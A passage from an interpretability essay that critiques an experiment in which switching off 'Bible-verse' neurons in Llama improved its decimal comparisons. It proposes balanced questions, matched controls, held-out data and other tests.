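The random sets in Transluce's test don't rule this out, because many neurons do very little on a given token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of their neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. The Gemma 3 models, which like Llama run all their neurons on every token, needed between 21.5% and 37.9%. If Llama is similar, about 310 to 390 of any 500 random neurons could be switched off with little effect. The Bible-verse neurons were probably much more active, since a cluster of them had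 stood out in the attribution ranking.

The other concepts that the linter surfaced are a better control because they also came from neurons that looked important. Yet switching off the 500 neurons for the weakest concept left accuracy at 55%. Climbing, one of these other concepts, should have interfered with Llama's comparison if any active concept could, because American climbers grade routes 5.9, 5.10, 5.11 and so on, in the same order as verses.

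But switching off these sets may have removed very different amounts of activity, because many of the 500 neurons found by a search for climbing or software versions are probably loosely related to the topic.

A matched control would settle this. For each Bible-verse neuron, a researcher would pick another neuron in the same layer that fires about as strongly on the same questions but has an unrelated description. If accuracy stays near 55% with the matched set switched off, the improvement doesn't come from just switching off active neurons. If it rises to 76%, the improvement doesn't depend on the neurons' link to Bible verses.

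A second set of neurons, matched to the Bible-verse set on attribution, would be a harder test. A commenter under the LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* points out that sorting by gradient should produce a small, influential set of neurons even if neurons were random. Neurons with equal attribution should have roughly equal effects on the token "11", whatever their descriptions. If switching off this second set works as well as switching off the Bible-verse set, the descriptions were a convenient way to find neurons that favour "11", but they don't explain why those neurons favour it.

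The choice of zero also matters. Arora and colleagues note that setting activations to zero can push a model into states it doesn't normally enter. In their main tests, they instead set each neuron to its average activation over a dataset. Their overall results on grammar held with either method, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody appears to have checked whether the same is true for decimals.

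### A repaired comparison or a changed preference

In all 1,280 questions, the larger number has one digit after the decimal point and the smaller number has two. A model could therefore score 100% by always choosing the shorter number. Accuracy would rise if the intervention made Llama better at comparing decimals, but also if it only made Llama less likely to answer with a number that has two digits after the decimal point. Sandoval's five pairs have the same limitation.

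The missing kind of question is one like 9.1 versus 9.13, where the longer number is larger:

| Pair | Larger decimal | Digits read as whole numbers | Always the shorter number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 (wrong) | 9.8 (right) |
| 9.1 and 9.13 | 9.13 | 9.13 (right) | 9.1 (wrong) |
| 9.80 and 9.11 | 9.80 | 9.80 (right) | No preference |

Suppose Llama favours the longer number by 3 to 2 in both of the first two pairs, and switching off the neurons divides those odds by three, to 1 to 2. Llama would then correctly answer 9.8 to the first question and wrongly answer 9.1 to the second. This would look like a fix on Transluce's questions, but the gains and losses would cancel out on a balanced set.

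Such a bias is plausible because Meng and colleagues found the concept by ranking neurons on how much each raised the probability of "11", and a neuron can do that by favouring two-digit numbers in general. A neuron that raises "8" and "11" equally, at the expense of every other token, also has a positive attribution for "11", even though it doesn't help "11" beat "8". Arora and colleagues avoid this problem in their grammar tests by measuring the difference between the two candidate answers.

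This argument rests on the design of the questions, and there is no direct evidence that a bias explains the gain. The chapter-and-verse hypothesis also predicts a preference for the longer number, because the later verse is the longer number in every pair. But it implies that Llama has a sound way of comparing decimals that the verse neurons disturb, so with those neurons off, Llama should still choose 9.13 over 9.1. If switching them off only changes its preference, Llama should start choosing 9.1. A few hundred extra questions like this one would distinguish the two explanations with very little extra work.

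Meng and colleagues didn't report how switching off the 500 neurons affects other tasks. It would be useful to test other arithmetic and ordinary text prediction, but the most informative test would be ordering Bible verses. If the neurons carry verse order, Llama should get worse at saying whether 9:11 comes after 9:8. If it doesn't, either the information is also stored elsewhere or these neurons never carried it.

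### Finding and testing on the same questions

Picking the best of several concepts on one set of questions favours whichever concept got lucky on that set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux and colleagues point out that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test findings against explicit alternatives.

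Luck can't account for much of Transluce's gain of 21 percentage points. Even if the 1,280 questions count as only 320 independent ones, because each pair appears four times, the standard error is about 3 points.

Because of the reuse, it is unclear whether Bible verses would also rank first for other numbers, such as prices or decimals with three digits. The usual remedy is to choose the concept on one set of examples and measure its effect on another. Arora and colleagues did this in their grammar tests, using 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons and 40 new pairs to test them.

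### Whether descriptions capture what neurons do

The name "Bible-verse neurons" depends on machine-written descriptions, and an early test found such descriptions often inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions that Bills and colleagues had produced for GPT-2 XL. On text that fitted a description, the neuron fired 64% of the time. When a neuron fired, the text fitted its description only half the time. One neuron, described as firing for days of the week, fired for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

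Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers. In their illustration, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while some neurons are set to the values they had for the year 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most of the tasks they tested, neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better, but still far worse than neurons chosen because they fired on the relevant tokens and not on others.

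Transluce's descriptions are newer and better than those for GPT-2 XL, an old model. In the decimal test, switching off neurons chosen by description did about 20 percentage points better than switching off random ones, whereas the older descriptions mostly failed such a test. Transluce's choices haven't yet been compared with neurons chosen by activation, which were much harder to beat than random ones in Huang and colleagues' study.

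In a 2026 case study on state capitals, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution on a question about Dallas. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed Llama's top answer in line with their labels, but steering the "state" group did not. This is good evidence that descriptions can identify what neurons do, though picking 23 out of 257 by hand favours the neurons that are easiest to understand.

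In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the number depends on the cutoff for weak activations.

A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed evidence from another Qwen model. AI agents experimented on the model's neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A separate model then used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when they fire unusually strongly, roughly in the top or bottom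 3% of their range, and that the descriptions are most accurate there.

Transluce's explainer wrote its description of each neuron from the texts on which that neuron fired most strongly. The descriptions of the Bible-verse neurons therefore probably apply if the neurons fire that strongly on "9.11", but are much less reliable if they fire only moderately. In that case, the neurons may be responding to something more general, such as two numbers with a mark between them. A researcher could check by comparing each neuron's activation on the decimal questions with its usual range.

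Critics of Goodfire's work have mostly raised other issues. inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even neurons with clear individual functions would be hard to follow in such numbers. inneratom-ai has only counted neurons so far and plans to test their descriptions in a later study. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) draws attention to the prompts researchers use to study neurons, since one purpose of interpretability is to explain behaviour in unusual situations. A trick question about decimals is closer to such a situation than random web text is.

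The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme and concerns the model Transluce studied. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One layer 28 neuron, L28 n2760, adds the token "John" whether the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its description in Transluce's database doesn't mention John. The description is about when the neuron fires, so it can be accurate and still leave out the neuron's effect on the output.

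The same could be true of the Bible-verse neurons. Because a neuron's pattern is fixed, one that fires on both verses and decimals makes the same kind of contribution to each. If that pattern promotes two-digit numbers, it would explain the error even if the neuron doesn't encode verse order. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, so it should often be possible to tell what a neuron contributes. Identifying what the 500 Bible-verse neurons contribute would be one of the most useful follow-ups to Transluce's experiment.

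Two other results suggest caution about treating all 500 neurons alike. Arora and colleagues could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions about state capitals by steering a single neuron. Likewise, a few of the Bible-verse neurons may account for most of the effect of switching off the whole set. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even neurons closely tied to one concept respond to others, but often at different strengths. Switching off such a neuron removes its responses to all of them. Changing its activation only within the range typical of verses would be a more precise test.

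### Errors in attribution

Monitor's attribution score is a straight-line estimate, so it can be badly wrong if a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose a neuron with activation e adds 1 − exp(−2e) to the log probability of "11", and e is 2. The slope there is about 0.037, so the attribution is 2 × 0.037, or about 0.07. Switching the neuron off would lower the log probability by about 0.98, more than thirteen times as much. If the curve were instead flat near zero and steep at the current activation, the attribution would be too large.

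In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that a similar one-slope estimate was mostly accurate for sparse autoencoder features but understated effects in the earliest layers. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averaged the slope over ten points between the original and changed activations. Arora and colleagues got better results on neurons with RelP, which holds the model's nonlinear parts fixed while calculating the slopes and needs only one backward pass.

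Such errors can't have produced the 76%, because Meng and colleagues measured it by switching neurons off. But they chose which concepts to try partly from the attribution ranking, and a concept that matters more than Bible verses could have ranked low.

### Comparison with rewording the prompt

A user who only wants the right answer could ask a clearer question. Rewording helped with some chatbots, and a change of format helped with Llama in Sandoval's test. Writing 9.80 instead of 9.8 might also help. None of these methods has a published score on Transluce's 1,280 questions, so it is unknown whether switching off neurons works better.

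*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer models about as well as methods that require training. The study chose neurons by both what makes them fire and what they contribute, while Monitor's search uses only descriptions of what makes them fire. The result makes neurons a reasonable tool for steering, but adding a sentence to the prompt takes even less work.

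Meng and colleagues could fairly answer that they wanted to find the cause of the error, and that a better prompt doesn't reveal it. But comparing the neurons under different wordings can help find it. If verse neurons cause the error, a wording that fixes the answer should usually make them fire less or reduce their effect on the answer. If they remain just as active and influential, something else must have changed.

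### Controls for a repeat of the experiment

Marks and colleagues' study is a good template for a stricter test, because they knew in advance which cue was spurious. They trained a classifier on the internal states of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

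They then applied a method they call SHIFT. They found 67 sparse autoencoder features that contributed to the classifier's decisions, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. The judgement required no biographies that separated gender from profession. For the final test, though, they used a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
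|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Transluce's experiment has no equivalent of the second column, which measures agreement with gender. That agreement fell almost to the 50% expected by chance, so SHIFT had removed the classifier's reliance on the spurious cue as well as improving its answers. The last row shows how much improvement was possible. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses SHIFT as a baseline on the same task.

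Marks and colleagues also tried the method with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. This is weaker evidence against Monitor than it seems, because their "neurons" included directions in a layer's output, while Monitor uses the hidden units inside the MLP block. Arora and colleagues found that explanations using hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those using MLP outputs.

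Anyone repeating the decimal experiment could borrow from this design:

1. **Balance the questions.** Use equal numbers of pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 and pairs like 9.1 and 9.13, and report accuracy on each kind separately.
2. **Hold some back.** Choose the concept on one set of numbers and test it on another.
3. **Match the controls.** Compare the Bible-verse neurons with others of equal activation, and then of equal attribution.
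4. **Vary the intervention.** Try average activations as well as zero, and smaller sets than 500.
5. **Look for damage.** Test verse ordering, which should get worse, and unrelated tasks, which shouldn't.
6. **Include simple alternatives.** Run the same questions with clearer wording and in several prompt formats, and fine-tune a copy of the model to show how much improvement is possible.
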